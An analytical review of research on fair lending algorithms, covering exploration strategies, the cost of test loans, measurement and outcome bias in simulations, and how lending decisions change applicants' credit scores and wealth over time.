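Probability-weighted exploration probably earns more because its exploratory loans lose less money. In the running example, an exploratory loan to someone with a 60% chance of repaying loses 0.16 on average, and one to someone with a 20% chance loses 0.72. Random exploration makes more loans to people with the lower chance of repaying. Lee and colleagues suggest that the naive rule falls behind because it gathers too little data on the minority.

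The counterfactual rule narrows the gap under outcome bias because its training pushes B's estimates up, whether or not the records are right. This fits Lee and colleagues' comparison of how accurate the decisions were in each group. Under historical outcome bias, the naive rule had the smallest accuracy gap, while under measurement bias the counterfactual rule's gap was close to zero. The files look alike in the two settings, so each rule should make similar decisions in both, apart from differences in the size of the budget. But the researchers check those decisions against a different truth in each setting, so raising B's estimates corrects an error under measurement bias and creates one under historical outcome bias.

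For the biased proxy, Lee and colleagues say that the counterfactual rule's estimates inherit the distortion in the recorded resources. That cannot be the whole explanation, because all five rules use the same recorded resources. An ordinary logistic regression that includes group membership can learn to correct for a constant understatement, because people in B repay more often than their recorded resources suggest. The derivative of the counterfactual objective shows that it responds only weakly to the outcomes of people near the bottom of the ranking, so the counterfactual rule may never learn the right correction. This is an inference from the formula, and comparing the weights that the two methods give to group membership would test it.

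Every rule fails under the interaction bias, but for a different reason. The model is a logistic regression that, as far as the paper describes it, gives resources the same weight for everyone. More resources mean more repayment in group A, but the bias cancels some or all of that benefit in group B. The model therefore overestimates how likely high earners in B are to repay. When they default, its estimates fall for the whole group, including people with modest resources who would have repaid. Exploration cannot solve this, because the bank already has plenty of data but is using the wrong kind of model.

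Giving each group its own weight for resources would improve the estimates, but a gap in approvals would probably remain because high earners in B really are worse risks than high earners in A. Lee and colleagues describe this setting as a corrupted proxy, which would make the persistent gap look like a failure to correct for bad data. For the four rules that only try to predict repayment, the generator's documentation supports a less discouraging reading, in which part of the gap reflects a real difference that accurate predictions would preserve.

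### Where the study contradicts itself

The most serious contradiction is about profit. In the main text, Lee and colleagues report that the counterfactual rule gives better fairness and profit as outcome measurement bias grows, but in the appendix they call it consistently the least profitable rule. In both places, they report that it narrows the selection-rate gap under outcome bias. The paper's conclusion that a lender can improve fairness and profit at once depends on the main-text version.

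One possible explanation is that the two parts count profit differently. The paper specifies that its fairness measures use true outcomes, but not which outcomes its profit figures use. In the example with understated records, levelling up earns more than a single threshold when profit is calculated from true outcomes (29.0 against 27.5) and less when it is calculated from recorded ones (12.2 against 17.0). Switching between true and recorded outcomes could also reverse the ranking of the five rules under measurement bias. It would not explain why the counterfactual rule also comes last in other settings, but the main text makes no strong claim for its profit in those settings.

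If Lee and colleagues kept the cutoff from Baumann and colleagues' data generator, a rule's profit at one strength of bias is not comparable with its profit at another, though different rules can still be compared at the same strength. The generator sets the cutoff for repayment at the mean of the recorded scores and uses it for both true and recorded outcomes. Measurement bias lowers that mean, so more people truly repay. If the groups are equal in size and scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 3, the share of applicants who repay rises from 50% with no bias to 63% at a strength of 2 and 75% at a strength of 4. The loan budget also rises, because it is set at 80% of the number of true repayers. When most applicants repay, choosing the wrong ones reduces profit less, which may be why the counterfactual rule's disadvantage in profit disappears so quickly in the main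 text.

The paper also labels the groups inconsistently. Its text makes Z = 0 the disadvantaged minority and treats a negative gap as a disadvantage for that group, but its equations and the generator lower the scores of Z = 1. Unless the researchers swapped the labels before calculating the gaps, a negative gap means that the group harmed by the bias has the higher approval rate. The absolute sizes of the gaps and the rankings by size are the same either way. Claims about which group a rule helped, or whether it overcorrected, are not safe until someone checks the code.

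Two of the other discrepancies matter less. The text describes ten quarters while the parameter list gives eight rounds, so each had either 2,000 or 2,500 applicants. This affects how much each rule could learn and how much profit it could accumulate, but is unlikely to change the order of rules whose results differ clearly. The parameter grid has 32,805 configurations. The paper reports 10,935, exactly a third, which would happen if one three-valued parameter were left out. This affects the pooled distributions but not the rankings under a single bias. The paper also describes a setting of 2 as the number of city zones, but the generator's documentation defines that parameter as the weight of the zone in the score. The results for historical bias on zones therefore apply to a stronger neighbourhood effect than a reader would expect.

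The sweep also has gaps. The grid includes historical bias on resources, but this is not among the five biases for which the paper lists separate rankings, even though a real difference in income is the most familiar reason for unequal repayment. The grid leaves out under-representation and omitted variables entirely. Lee and colleagues argue that exploration helps because lenders know too little about groups they have seldom served, but they never vary how many records the bank has from each group. In *Simulating Biases for Interpretable Fairness in Offline and Online Classifiers*, Inácio, Kokkinogenis and colleagues (2025) built a separate simulation of loan applications with adjustable bias, in which individual agents interact. Running the five rules on it, with a small and a large group B, would test Lee and colleagues' argument and show how much the rankings depend on one set of linear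 equations.

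## Do the first rounds of data collection decide later profit?

In Lee and colleagues' simulations, each rule's quarterly profit levelled off after the first few quarters. Lee and colleagues suggest that the way a bank handles uncertainty during its initial data collection largely determines long-run differences in profit. This is plausible, but the simulations can't establish it. If it is true, a bank should do most of its exploring in its first year, because a bad start would be hard to correct later.

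### Why level profit lines don't settle the question

All five rules start with a model trained on the same first-quarter data, which include every applicant's outcome.

From the second quarter on, the exploring rules explore in every round. A rule that explores well early also explores well late, so the results can't show whether the early or the late exploration mattered.

The rules also keep choosing different people, and that alone can produce level lines at different heights. Suppose two banks have learned the same things, and each makes five exploratory loans a quarter. One lends to people with a 60% chance of repaying and loses 0.8 a quarter on average. The other lends to people with a 20% chance and loses 3.6. The gap of 2.8 appears as soon as they start exploring, stays the same while they continue, and would disappear if both stopped. It does not depend on early data.

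Profits may also level off because there is little left to learn. The simulated applicants don't change from quarter to quarter, and the model is simple. In their study of hiring, Li and colleagues note that a model that never explores may do as well as one that does when the starting data are rich and applicant quality is stable. When they simulated changes in quality over time, exploring algorithms learned about the changes more effectively. A real lender's early data also go out of date, which makes the first few quarters less decisive.

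Ten quarters is also a short run. Lee and colleagues note that in Kilbertus and colleagues' experiments, the exploring rules did not dominate until round 50. A simulation that ends at round ten would miss such a late reversal.

The simulated bank updates the same model each quarter and never refits it from scratch, so later estimates start from earlier ones and early errors could persist. This favours the claim, but the persistence would come from the training method, and a bank could avoid it by refitting.

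### A simulation that could settle it

A better test would give three simulated banks the same applicants and vary only the timing of their exploration. One bank would explore in quarters 2 to 4, another would make the same number of exploratory loans in quarters 8 to 10, and a third would never explore. After quarter 10, none of them would explore, and all three would use the same cutoff for ten more quarters. Any difference in profit over those ten quarters would have to come from the data they had gathered.

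Another version would let two banks use different rules for three quarters and then swap rules. If early data determine later profit, each bank should go on earning roughly what its first rule would have earned, whereas the profits should swap too if current choices matter more. The test would also be better if it started from a small or skewed set of loans, as most lenders do, instead of a fully labelled first quarter.

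The running example suggests what the first test might find. A bank that wrongly rejects group B's middle band loses 1.5 units a quarter until it corrects its estimate. If it corrects the estimate at the end of the third year instead of the first, it loses an extra 12 units. After the correction, it earns as much per quarter as a bank that never made the mistake. Early data permanently affect quarterly profit only if the bank never corrects the error, and a profit-seeking bank will pay to correct it only if it expects to get the money back.

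### When does a test pay for itself?

Suppose the bank rejects a band of applicants, 30 each quarter, and has no useful records on them. It considers repayment rates of 0.75 and 0.6 equally likely for this band. A loan earns 0.05 on average at the higher rate and loses 0.16 at the lower one, so the expected loss is 0.055 per loan, or 5.5 for a test of 100 loans.

If the rate is 0.75, the bank can lend to the whole band from then on and earn 1.5 a quarter. If it is 0.6, the bank goes back to rejecting the band and gains nothing. The expected gain is 0.75 a quarter, so the test pays for itself a little over seven quarters after it ends. The test itself takes at least four quarters, because it requires 100 loans and only 30 people apply each quarter.

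This assumes the test always gives the right answer. Lending to a bad band loses more than three times as much as lending to a good one earns, so after the test the bank should lend only if it is at least 76% sure of the higher rate. It needs at least 70 repayments out of 100 to be that sure. A band with a true rate of 0.75 passes about 90% of the time, and one with a rate of 0.6 passes about 2%. Allowing for these errors, the expected gain falls to 0.61 a quarter and the payback time rises to nine quarters.

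The same calculation for other test sizes gives the following results, without discounting.

| Loans in the test | Expected cost | Expected gain per later quarter | Quarters to recover the cost | Net gain after 10 quarters | Net gain after 40 quarters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1.1 | 0.19 | 5.8 | 0.8 | 6.5 |
| 50 | 2.75 | 0.43 | 6.4 | 1.6 | 14.5 |
| 100 | 5.5 | 0.61 | 9.0 | 0.6 | 19.0 |
| 200 | 11.0 | 0.72 | 15.3 | −3.8 | 17.8 |

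Of these four tests, the 50-loan test is best over ten quarters, and the 100-loan test is best over 40. A bank could do better than any of them by watching the results as they come in and stopping early if too many borrowers default.

The bank's starting beliefs matter at least as much as the size of the test. If the bank sees only a one-in-four chance that the higher rate is true, a test of 100 loans costs 10.75 and gains at most 0.375 a quarter, even if its result is always right. The bank then needs at least 29 quarters to recover the cost.

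### Why a small group may never be tested

Suppose instead that group B is a fifth of the size, so that only six people from this band apply each quarter. The bank still needs about 100 loans to measure the repayment rate equally well, and they still cost 5.5. Finding 100 applicants would take 17 quarters. The expected gain is only a fifth as large, about 0.12 a quarter, so the payback time rises from nine quarters to 45, or more than 11 years.

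A smaller test doesn't help much. Even the test that pays back soonest, with about 25 loans, takes about seven years (28 quarters) to do so. A bank that counts only its profit over the next five years would therefore never test this band, although it thinks there is an even chance that lending to these people would be profitable.

The bank also pays the whole cost of a test, while other lenders share the benefit because they can see the credit history of a borrower who repays. If five banks each had six such applicants a quarter and pooled their results, together they would recover the cost of 100 loans in nine quarters. Without pooling, someone else may have to pay, for example through a subsidy like the one Komiyama and Noda propose for hiring.

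### What test loans cost a real lender

A lender in South Africa made a profit on its test loans, although the calculation assumes that such loans lose money on average. Karlan and Zinman (2008), in *Expanding Credit Access*, worked with a company that made small loans to working people, nearly always for four months at an annual rate of about 200%. In late 2004, about 3,000 new customers applied at eight of its branches. Loan officers approved 1,405 of them and rejected 705 as clearly bad risks. Another 787 fell short of the normal standard but were close enough to reconsider.

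A computer randomly chose 325 of these 787 for the loan officers to approve. The officers had financial reasons to be cautious and approved only 53% of them, so the experiment produced 172 marginal loans.

| | Marginal loans | Normal loans to new customers |
|---|---|---|
| Number of loans | 172 | 1,405 |
| Repaid in full | 71.5% | 76.4% |

The lender made an estimated 201 rand (about $32) on each marginal loan after the cost of staff time. That was substantially less than on a normal loan but enough to satisfy its managers. The test was profitable from the start, so the lender had no cost to recover.

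The repayment rate happens to match the running example's break-even point, but the South African loans paid better. Someone who borrowed 1,000 rand owed 1,470, so the lender would break even at a repayment rate of 68% even if defaulters paid nothing. The profit was also too high for all defaulters to have paid nothing, so many presumably paid some instalments first.

This is good evidence that a lender's cutoff can be too strict, but it isn't a fair estimate of what exploration costs in general. The company agreed to the trial because its senior managers already suspected that branch staff were turning away good customers. The staff also chose which of the 325 got loans, and a pure lottery might have done worse. Karlan and Zinman call their exact profit figures speculative.

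The trial can't show whether early information raises later profit either, because the company merged into a larger bank before it could use the results to change its policy. But a lender may still gain from an early approval by keeping the customer, even if it learns nothing about anyone else. The company's returning customers usually took larger and longer loans and defaulted less, and the marginal borrowers seemed to follow this pattern.

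### Exploration in hiring

The company that Li and colleagues studied is a less favourable case for exploration. Its starting data were fairly rich, with outcomes for 2,617 interviewed applicants. Over the next 16 months, the exploring algorithm's estimated hiring rate was five percentage points below that of the algorithm that did not explore, so exploration had not yet produced a net gain. Li and colleagues suggest that exploration may have led to weaker choices, particularly early on.

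That estimate relies on reweighting, and a more direct comparison gives a different result. Li and colleagues compared people the company had interviewed whom only one of the two algorithms ranked in the top quarter. The company hired 14% of the exploring algorithm's picks and 10% of the other's, though the overall differences between the algorithms do not appear to be significant.

The study may also understate the benefit of exploring, because the algorithms could learn only from people whom the recruiters had interviewed. If the exploring algorithm chose 50 theatre graduates but the recruiters had interviewed only five, it would receive only five outcomes. It would then remain uncertain about theatre graduates and keep choosing them for longer than in real use.

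Li and colleagues also studied marginal applicants without a lottery, using the fact that the company assigned applications to recruiters at random. A recruiter at the 75th percentile of leniency let through 50% more applicants than one at the 25th. The researchers could estimate outcomes for people who got an interview only because they were assigned a lenient recruiter. Within this group, applicants with high scores from the exploring algorithm were more likely to be hired than those with low scores, and also more likely to be Black or Hispanic.

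The closest real-world evidence for lasting effects of early exploration concerns affirmative action. Li and colleagues cite a 2017 study by Miller in which temporary programmes produced lasting gains in minority representation. These programmes resemble the early-only arm of the proposed simulation, but the outcome is representation, and profit might behave differently.

### Limiting the risk

A lender can make exploration cheaper by limiting how far below its cutoff it goes. Yang, Liu and Naghizadeh (2021), in *Adaptive Data Debiasing through Bounded Exploration*, propose a method that does this and adjusts the limit as data come in:

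1. The bank sets a cutoff from its current estimates and approves everyone above it.
2. It picks a reference point below the cutoff, such as its estimate of the median defaulter's score.
3. It sets a lower limit so that it expects to find as many defaulters between the limit and the reference point as between the reference point and the cutoff.
4. It approves applicants between the limit and the cutoff with a small probability, which falls over time.
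5. It moves the reference point to the median score of the defaulters it actually finds in that range, and then repeats the process.

Suppose the cutoff is 650, the reference point 600 and the lower limit 560. If 30 of the 40 defaulters in this range score below 600, the bank's estimate was too high, so the bank moves the reference point down. Yang and colleagues prove that the estimates approach the truth if the distribution of scores has a single peak and the bank is wrong about only one feature of it, such as its average. A bank that never explores ends up overestimating scores, because it sees only the people above its cutoff.

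In the simulations, deeper exploration led to fewer wrong decisions in total, but shallower exploration did better when mistakes about people far from the cutoff counted much more heavily. The best depth therefore depends on how much worse those mistakes are for the lender than mistakes near the cutoff.

They also tested the method on American census records, treating people who earned more than $50,000 as qualified. They built a deliberately biased starting estimate from 2.5% of the records and fed in the rest over time. The method corrected most of the estimates, but not the one for qualified people who were not white, of whom the file had only 1,080. That estimate improved at first but was still wrong when the records ran out. It became accurate when the researchers added artificial records for that group. A small group can therefore stay misjudged even when the bank is willing to explore.

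A fairness requirement can also slow this method down. If equal opportunity lowers group B's cutoff, it narrows the range between the cutoff and the lower limit, and Yang and colleagues prove that the estimates for B then improve more slowly. Their result compares two banks that both explore. For a bank that doesn't explore, a lower cutoff for B may still be the only source of new information.

### Small loans as a cheaper test

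*Adaptive Bounded Exploration and Intermediate Actions for Data Debiasing* (Yang, Liu and Naghizadeh, 2025) considers testing people with small loans. These put less money at risk but are a less reliable test, because some people who would default on a full loan can repay a small one.

Suppose half of the people who would default on a full loan would repay a small one. A band that repays full loans at a rate of 0.75 then repays small ones at 0.875, and a band at 0.6 repays them at 0.8. The difference between the bands shrinks from 15 points to 7.5, so the bank needs about two and a half times as many loans to detect it equally well. But if each small loan is a tenth of the usual size and has the same profit margin, the bank earns about 4.3 on average from 250 small loans, whereas it loses 5.5 on 100 full loans.

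In practice the advantage would be smaller. Every loan has fixed costs for checking the applicant and collecting payments, and these take a larger share of the profit on a small loan. The bank also has to know how many people can repay a small loan but not a full one, or it will be too optimistic about the band. At 30 applicants a quarter, 250 loans take more than two years.

Yang and colleagues prove that small loans slow down learning but still reduce the total loss under certain conditions. If full test loans have a net cost, these conditions require fewer applicants after the test than during it, which would be unusual for a lender with a long horizon. But the conditions are sufficient, not necessary. In simulations based on census and credit-score data, with 500 applicants during the test and 500 after it, small loans led to a lower total loss than full ones.

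### Is it fair to approve people at random?

A lottery gives similar people different answers. Lee and colleagues think this is especially hard to justify when decisions greatly affect people's lives. They also cite research showing that people judge a random procedure partly by how familiar it is, so customers may resent a lottery even if it is legal.

But a fixed cutoff also treats similar people differently. With a cutoff of 0.714, the bank always rejects someone at 0.713 and always approves someone at 0.715, although its estimates are far too rough to tell them apart. A lottery at least gives people with the same estimate the same chance. It can also be limited to people who would otherwise be rejected, as the South African lottery was, and nobody who met that lender's normal standard lost a loan because of it. This defence is weaker if the lender has a fixed budget, because each test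 loan then replaces a loan to someone with a better estimate.

The more serious objection is that some borrowers will default and be worse off. In the test of 100 loans with even odds, 32 or 33 borrowers default on average. With the score changes assumed earlier (+50 points for a repayment, −100 for a default), the average credit score barely changes, but each defaulter loses 100 points. Defaulters may also face debt collectors and court action, as they did in South Africa. The information from their defaults helps the bank and perhaps later applicants, but not the defaulters themselves.

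On average, the South African applicants benefited. Karlan and Zinman surveyed 626 of the 787 households six to twelve months later. Applicants the computer had selected were 11 percentage points more likely to be working than the others, and their households were about 6 points less likely to have gone hungry in the previous month. Only about half of those selected got loans, so the effects on borrowers were probably about twice as large. After one and two years, selected applicants were about 7 points more likely to have a credit score, and the scores were no lower.

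There were also some signs of harm. Selected applicants reported somewhat more stress, although according to a summary by J-PAL, a research centre that promotes randomised trials of anti-poverty policies, men had fewer symptoms of depression. These averages combine people who repaid with the 28.5% who did not repay in full, so they could hide serious harm to the second group. A similar trial in Manila, described in Karlan and Zinman's *Expanding Microenterprise Credit Access*, had mixed effects on small businesses. There was some evidence that profits rose, apparently because owners let unproductive workers go.

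The case for test loans is therefore much stronger just below the cutoff than far below it. Lee and colleagues' simulated bank can lend to people with a 10% chance of repaying. A real lender could set a higher minimum chance of repayment, use smaller loans and be more lenient with people who default on a test loan. It should also check which group bears the risk, because rules that favour uncertain applicants may send most test loans, and most of the resulting defaults, to the under-represented group. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their method puts no fairness limits on exploration.

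Refusing to explore hurts applicants too. If the rejected band's true repayment rate is 0.75, the bank turns away 22 or 23 people every quarter who would have repaid. They are harder to notice than defaulters because no one sees how their loans would have turned out.

### Legal risk

In the United States, a lottery that ignores race and sex is not disparate treatment on those grounds, but one that gave different groups different odds probably would be. Unequal results across groups from a neutral lottery have carried less legal risk under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act since the CFPB removed the effects test in July 2026, though the courts could still restore the test.

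European law is more of a concern because it still covers indirect discrimination. Discrimination claims there often depend on finding a comparable person who was treated better, and a lottery makes such a person easy to find. The lender's best defence would be a record of each applicant's odds and the result of the draw, which would show that chance, not group membership, made the difference. The lender needs the odds anyway to weight its data correctly. Lee and colleagues say that the legal status of rules that explore in high-risk decisions is unclear.

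A lender that doesn't want to take this risk may still learn something without a lottery. If it assigns applications to loan officers at random, it can compare lenient officers with strict ones, as Li and colleagues did with recruiters. This costs nothing extra, but it reveals only the outcomes of applicants whom at least some officers already approve.

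## Does the trade-off persist when decisions change the applicants?

In the examples so far, lending could reveal an applicant's chance of repayment but not change it. Real loans can also change it. A borrower who repays builds a credit record and perhaps a business, while one who defaults may struggle with the debt for years, and either may apply again. If loans make group B's members safer customers, the bank might lose money on parity at first and earn it back later. The main studies of this possibility reach very different answers, largely because they make different assumptions about how loans affect borrowers.

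### How parity can raise or lower a group's scores

Liu and colleagues modeled how lending changes credit scores, assuming that people with higher scores are more likely to repay. They found that after one round of lending, demographic parity and equal opportunity can each raise a group's average score, leave it unchanged or lower it, depending on how many extra people the bank has to approve.

All three results can occur in one group. As before, assume that a repayment raises a borrower's score by 50 points and a default lowers it by 100. A loan then changes the score of someone with repayment chance p by 150p − 100 points on average. Suppose group B now has 100 applicants, of whom 10 have a 0.9 chance of repaying, 10 have 0.75, 10 have 0.69 and 70 have 0.6.

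| Approved in B | Change in B's mean score | Profit on B |
|---|---|---|
| 20% (profit only) | +4.75 | 3.1 |
| 30% | +5.10 | 2.8 |
| 50% | +3.10 | −0.4 |
| 81% | 0 | −5.4 |
| 90% | −0.90 | −6.8 |

Lending to 30% of group B instead of 20% raises the group's mean score, because the extra borrowers' repayment probabilities fall between 0.667, where a loan leaves a borrower's expected score unchanged, and 0.714, where the bank breaks even. Beyond 30%, each extra loan lowers the group's mean score. At 50%, the group still gains, but less than it would from a bank that ignored parity.

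Loans made purely for profit tend to raise scores as long as the bank's cutoff is the stricter of the two. According to Jabbari and Wang, repeating a one-round parity rule can widen the gap or make scores stagnate, while the profit-only rule avoids stagnation but may not close the gap.

### Investing in applicants over many rounds

A bank that plans ahead could treat some of these loans as investments. Jabbari and Wang extend their model to many rounds, again requiring the groups' mean scores to stay within a tolerance of each other. This requirement can cost nearly all the profit in one round, but they prove that over many rounds a simple investment policy can make the cost small. The bank lends to everyone whose score a loan is likely to raise, including people it expects to lose money on, and keeps lending to each until their first default.

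The policy works because scores have a maximum. Borrowers in any group who keep repaying eventually reach it, and A's members can't pull further ahead once they are there. The bank loses money on some borrowers while their scores are rising, but then has reliable customers in every remaining round. As the number of rounds grows without limit, the early losses become a negligible share of total profit. With a probability of at least 99%, the price of fairness then falls to a small multiple of the borrowers' initial chance of default.

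The fair bank gives up little profit, partly because it is compared with a profit-only bank that has the same foresight. In the proof, the profit-only bank would bring the same people up to the top score, since they are more profitable at that score. A patient bank would therefore follow much the same policy without a parity requirement.

The result depends on several assumptions. In the table, β is the part of A's lead in mean score that comes from people the bank may lend to, x_max is the top score, and N is a "sufficiently large constant".

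| Assumption | What it means with the running example's numbers |
|---|---|
| The bank never lends where it expects both a loss and a falling score | Nobody below 0.667 gets a loan |
| A's lead comes partly from people the bank may lend to | A is not ahead merely because of people who get no loans |
| Those people default with a probability of at most β/(N × x_max) | At most 2%, if β is 20, x_max is 100 and N is 10 |
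| Each repayment cuts the chance of default to a third or less | Someone at 0.69 rises to at least 0.90, then 0.97 |
| Borrowers with the top score always repay | No defaults at the top |

The limit on defaults is the hardest condition to accept. In the running example, the people worth investing in default between 29% and 33% of the time, so the theorem doesn't cover them. N would have to be about 0.7 to allow even a 29% default rate. If borrowers default only 2% of the time, lending to them loses money only when a default costs the bank more than 49 times what a repayment earns. With ordinary payoffs, everyone the theorem allows the bank to lend to is profitable from the start, so the bank has no unprofitable borrowers to invest in.

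The parity requirement can also be very loose. People who get no loans contribute some points to their group's mean score, and the tolerance must be at least β plus the larger of the two groups' contributions. Suppose A's mean is 60, with 55 points from eligible people and 5 from those who get no loans, while B's is 45, with 35 and 10 points respectively. If β is 19, the tolerance must be at least 29, so the 15-point gap between the groups meets the requirement before the bank makes any loans. Setting β at 2 lowers the minimum tolerance to 12, but then the default rate among eligible borrowers cannot exceed 0.2%.

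A second theorem drops the limit on defaults and reduces the price to zero. The bank must make many loans to each person before updating their score, so that luck averages out. The minimum is 5 × (points gained + points lost) × log T, where T is the number of rounds. With 50 and 100 points and 100 rounds, that is about 3,450 loans per person for each update. The theorem also assumes that a loan raises every applicant's expected score, so it excludes anyone whom lending would tend to harm. Jabbari and Wang call this assumption much milder than the earlier ones, but it doesn't describe consumer lending any better.

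### A million simulated borrowers

The simulation that accompanies the theorems is better evidence, because investment still does well in it even though one of their strictest assumptions fails. Jabbari and Wang generated a million people, 70% of them in group A, with scores from 0 to 100. The mean score was 90 in A and 70 in B. The chance of repayment rose linearly with score, from 0 to 1, so the theorems' assumption that a repayment cuts the chance of default to a third did not hold.

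They followed this population for 100 rounds under four policies: maximising the current round's profit, investing in score growth, keeping the expected gap between the means within a small tolerance, and forcing that gap to zero in every round. The investment policy reduced the gap and earned more in total than the other three.

It is harder to tell how long the bank had to wait for this profit, because the printed payoffs contradict the paper's assumptions. The paper lists a gain of 2 and a loss of 2 for the bank, and score changes of +2 and −14 for the borrower. The bank would then break even at a repayment chance of 0.5, but scores would rise on average only if the chance were above 0.875. Many profitable loans would therefore lower the borrower's score on average, which the paper says cannot happen in its examples. The bank's loss and the borrower's score loss were probably swapped by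 mistake. Switching them back satisfies the assumption and fits the paper's description of another example as having higher losses of both kinds.

On that reading, a typical member of B starts with a 70% chance of repaying and costs the bank 2.8 on the first loan. The borrower's expected score rises by 0.8 points in the first round and faster after that. Along this average path, the bank loses money on each loan for about 17 rounds and recovers its losses by about round 34. If a round is a quarter, the bank breaks even eight and a half years into the 25-year simulation, so a bank planning only five years ahead would expect a net loss.

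### When a fairer rule earns more in the next round

Valdrighi and colleagues look just one round ahead and need much weaker assumptions. Their bank uses existing data to find the best rule for each possible weight on fairness, from 0 to 1. The bank applies one of these rules, scores change, and the bank applies the same rule to the changed population. One weight dominates another if its rule does at least as well in this second round on both fairness and the bank's losses, and strictly better on one of them.

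They prove that under a Rawlsian aim, low weights can all be dominated, including a weight of zero. The condition is that an applicant exactly at the break-even point becomes more valuable to the bank after an approval than after a rejection. If the bank counts only realised profit, this holds whenever a repayment improves the borrower's chance of repaying the next loan. The expected value of approving such an applicant is

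l × (p⁺ − l/(g + l)),

where p⁺ is the chance of repayment after one repaid loan. If p⁺ is 0.75 in the running example, the value is about 0.036. Lending at the break-even point costs nothing on average, so even a small later benefit is enough for a slightly lower cutoff to pay.

An egalitarian aim makes this harder because the bank may also raise the cutoff for the advantaged group and lose good future customers there. The gain from the disadvantaged group must then outweigh this loss. The disadvantaged group must also not end up ahead, which would create a gap in the opposite direction.

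To see how large the effect could be, they simulated 500,000 applicants, 88% white and 12% Black, using American credit scores from 300 to 850. A default cost the bank five times what a repayment earned and lowered the borrower's score by 150 points, while a rejection lowered the applicant's score by 50. The most profitable cutoff for Black applicants was about 655.

| Points gained for a repayment | Weights below this are dominated | Cutoff for Black applicants at that weight |
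|---|---|---|
| 37.5 | 0.09 | 620 |
| 75 | 0.19 | 580 |
| 150 | 0.27 | 550 |

These results are for the Rawlsian aim, under which the cutoff for white applicants didn't move. Under the egalitarian aim, when applicants gained 75 points for a repayment, that cutoff rose from around 600 to 700 as the weight on fairness approached 0.4. White applicants are the large majority, so the bank's losses on them outweighed its gains on Black applicants. The bank therefore did best in the second round with no weight on fairness.

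The choice to penalise rejection favours lending. Liu and colleagues left a rejected applicant's score unchanged. Under that assumption, if repayment raises the score by 75 points, a loan is better for the applicant's score than a rejection only when the chance of repayment is above 0.667. If rejection lowers the score by 50 points, the threshold falls to 0.444. The penalty doesn't affect the bank's condition for profit, but it makes risky loans look much better for borrowers.

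A bank that measures success by accuracy can appear to benefit from harming applicants. In another test, repaying a loan added nothing to an applicant's credit score, while defaulting still lowered it by 150 points. As the bank put more weight on fairness, Black applicants' average chance of repayment fell, but the bank's accuracy improved in the second round because more of the people it rejected would have defaulted. Its realised profit did not improve.

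### The sacrifice in the first round

All these comparisons start after the rule has affected the applicants, so they leave out what the bank lost in the first round by approving people below break-even. Counting that loss can reverse the conclusion.

Suppose repaying a loan permanently raises a borrower's chance of repayment to 0.75, and the bank stops lending to anyone who defaults. A borrower with a 0.75 chance of repayment earns the bank 0.05 on average in the next round.

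| Chance of repayment now | Profit this round | Expected profit next round | Total over two rounds | Total with no time limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | −0.02 | 0.035 | +0.015 | +0.12 |
| 0.65 | −0.09 | 0.033 | −0.058 | +0.04 |
| 0.60 | −0.16 | 0.030 | −0.130 | −0.04 |

All three loans are good, and almost equally so, when judged only by the next round. Over two rounds, only the loan at 0.70 recovers its cost. The loan at 0.65 takes five further rounds to do so, and the loan at 0.60 never does.

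Counting the first round doesn't undermine the theorem for very small changes. Just below break-even, the initial loss is close to zero, and in this example lending is profitable over two rounds as long as the chance of repayment is at least about 0.69. The changes in the credit-score results are much bigger, with cutoffs 35 to 105 points lower. Valdrighi and colleagues don't add the two rounds together, so it isn't clear how many of the dominated weights would still be a mistake for a bank once its first-round loss is included.

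### A simulated society in which loans build wealth

*Simulating Eutopia* (Palit, Das and colleagues, 2026) models a lender whose decisions affect people's wealth and how often they apply, but not how reliably they repay. The simulator, Eutopia, has 12,000 men and 12,000 women. Their starting wealth is based on American census records, and the men start out richer. The average loan is about $30,000. When a borrower repays, the lender earns 18% of the loan and the borrower's wealth grows by 17% of it. When a borrower defaults, the lender loses the whole loan, but the borrower becomes no poorer. Each person has a fixed chance of repaying, between 75% and 95%, and the lender breaks even at about 85%.

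Richer groups apply more often, and every approval briefly encourages more applications from the same group. A small difference in wealth can therefore grow even when the decisions are unbiased. When the lender approved everyone, men's wealth grew about ten times as fast as women's.

The lender is a reinforcement learning program, which learns by trial and error. Palit and colleagues compared a learner that treats the population as fixed with one that accounts for how people will respond to its decisions. They gave each learner various fairness aims and ran every combination ten times. Each run had 3,000 episodes of 200 decision steps after an initial training period. The results below are for the second learner.

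| Lender's aim | Profit (millions) | Share of profit-only result | Men's wealth growth relative to women's | Men / women never served |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Profit only | 7.50 | 100% | 4.7 | not given |
| Equal opportunity, penalty on the gap | 7.44 | 99% | 4.0 | 24% / 21% |
| Equal opportunity, total for both groups | 6.76 | 90% | 1.8 | 25% / 17% |
| Equal opportunity, worse-off group | 6.71 | 90% | 1.2 | 26% / 15% |
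| Penalty on the wealth gap, fixed weight | 4.91 | 65% | 1.05 | 1% / 1% |
| Penalty on the wealth gap, self-adjusting weight | 1.30 | 17% | 1.06 | 0% / 0% |

The paper's main claim is that a lender can keep the groups' wealth close and still earn about two-thirds of the maximum profit. The lender earned that much with a fixed weight, but only 17% of the maximum when the weight adjusted itself, as it did for the other aims. With the self-adjusting weight, the lender approved about three-quarters of all applications and earned very little per loan. With the fixed weight, it approved just under 60% and chose safer borrowers. Profit therefore depends more on how strongly the lender enforces wealth parity than on whether it pursues parity at all.

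Even in the best version, the gap in dollars grew from about $13,000 to $47,000, though average wealth in each group rose by around $750,000, so the two groups' wealth grew at nearly the same rate. Averages over the ten runs can also hide larger gaps, since men finish ahead in some runs and women in others. For the self-adjusting version, the gap is $72,000 if the researchers first average each group's wealth over all the runs, but $252,000 if they measure the gap in each run and then average the gaps.

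Under equal opportunity, 15% to 26% of each group never received a loan. The fairness aim may not be the cause, because the lender met the requirement early, the penalty dropped to almost nothing, and the lender then behaved much like a profit-only lender. Palit and colleagues don't report how many people the profit-only lender never served, so these shares have no baseline. It is also unclear whether the people left out lost anything they would have wanted in real life, because a loan in Eutopia can't hurt the borrower, which makes wider lending always look better.

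The paper also argues that a lender needs the second kind of learner to achieve long-term parity, but a result in an appendix weakens this claim. A different standard learner, which does not model people's responses, earned 5.26 million with a wealth penalty and ended with a gap of $8,000, both better than the headline policy. It did this by settling on nearly the same score cutoff for men and women. The researchers set this learner aside because it settled on much the same cutoff under most of the other aims too.

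### When rejected applicants stop applying

With a penalty on the equal opportunity gap, Eutopia's lender approved 65% of both men's and women's applications. But men filed 5.8 million applications and women 1.5 million, so men received four times as many loans per person, a disparity that approval rates don't show. The share of women getting a loan in each episode rose early on, then fell below 2%, while the share of men rose to 12%.

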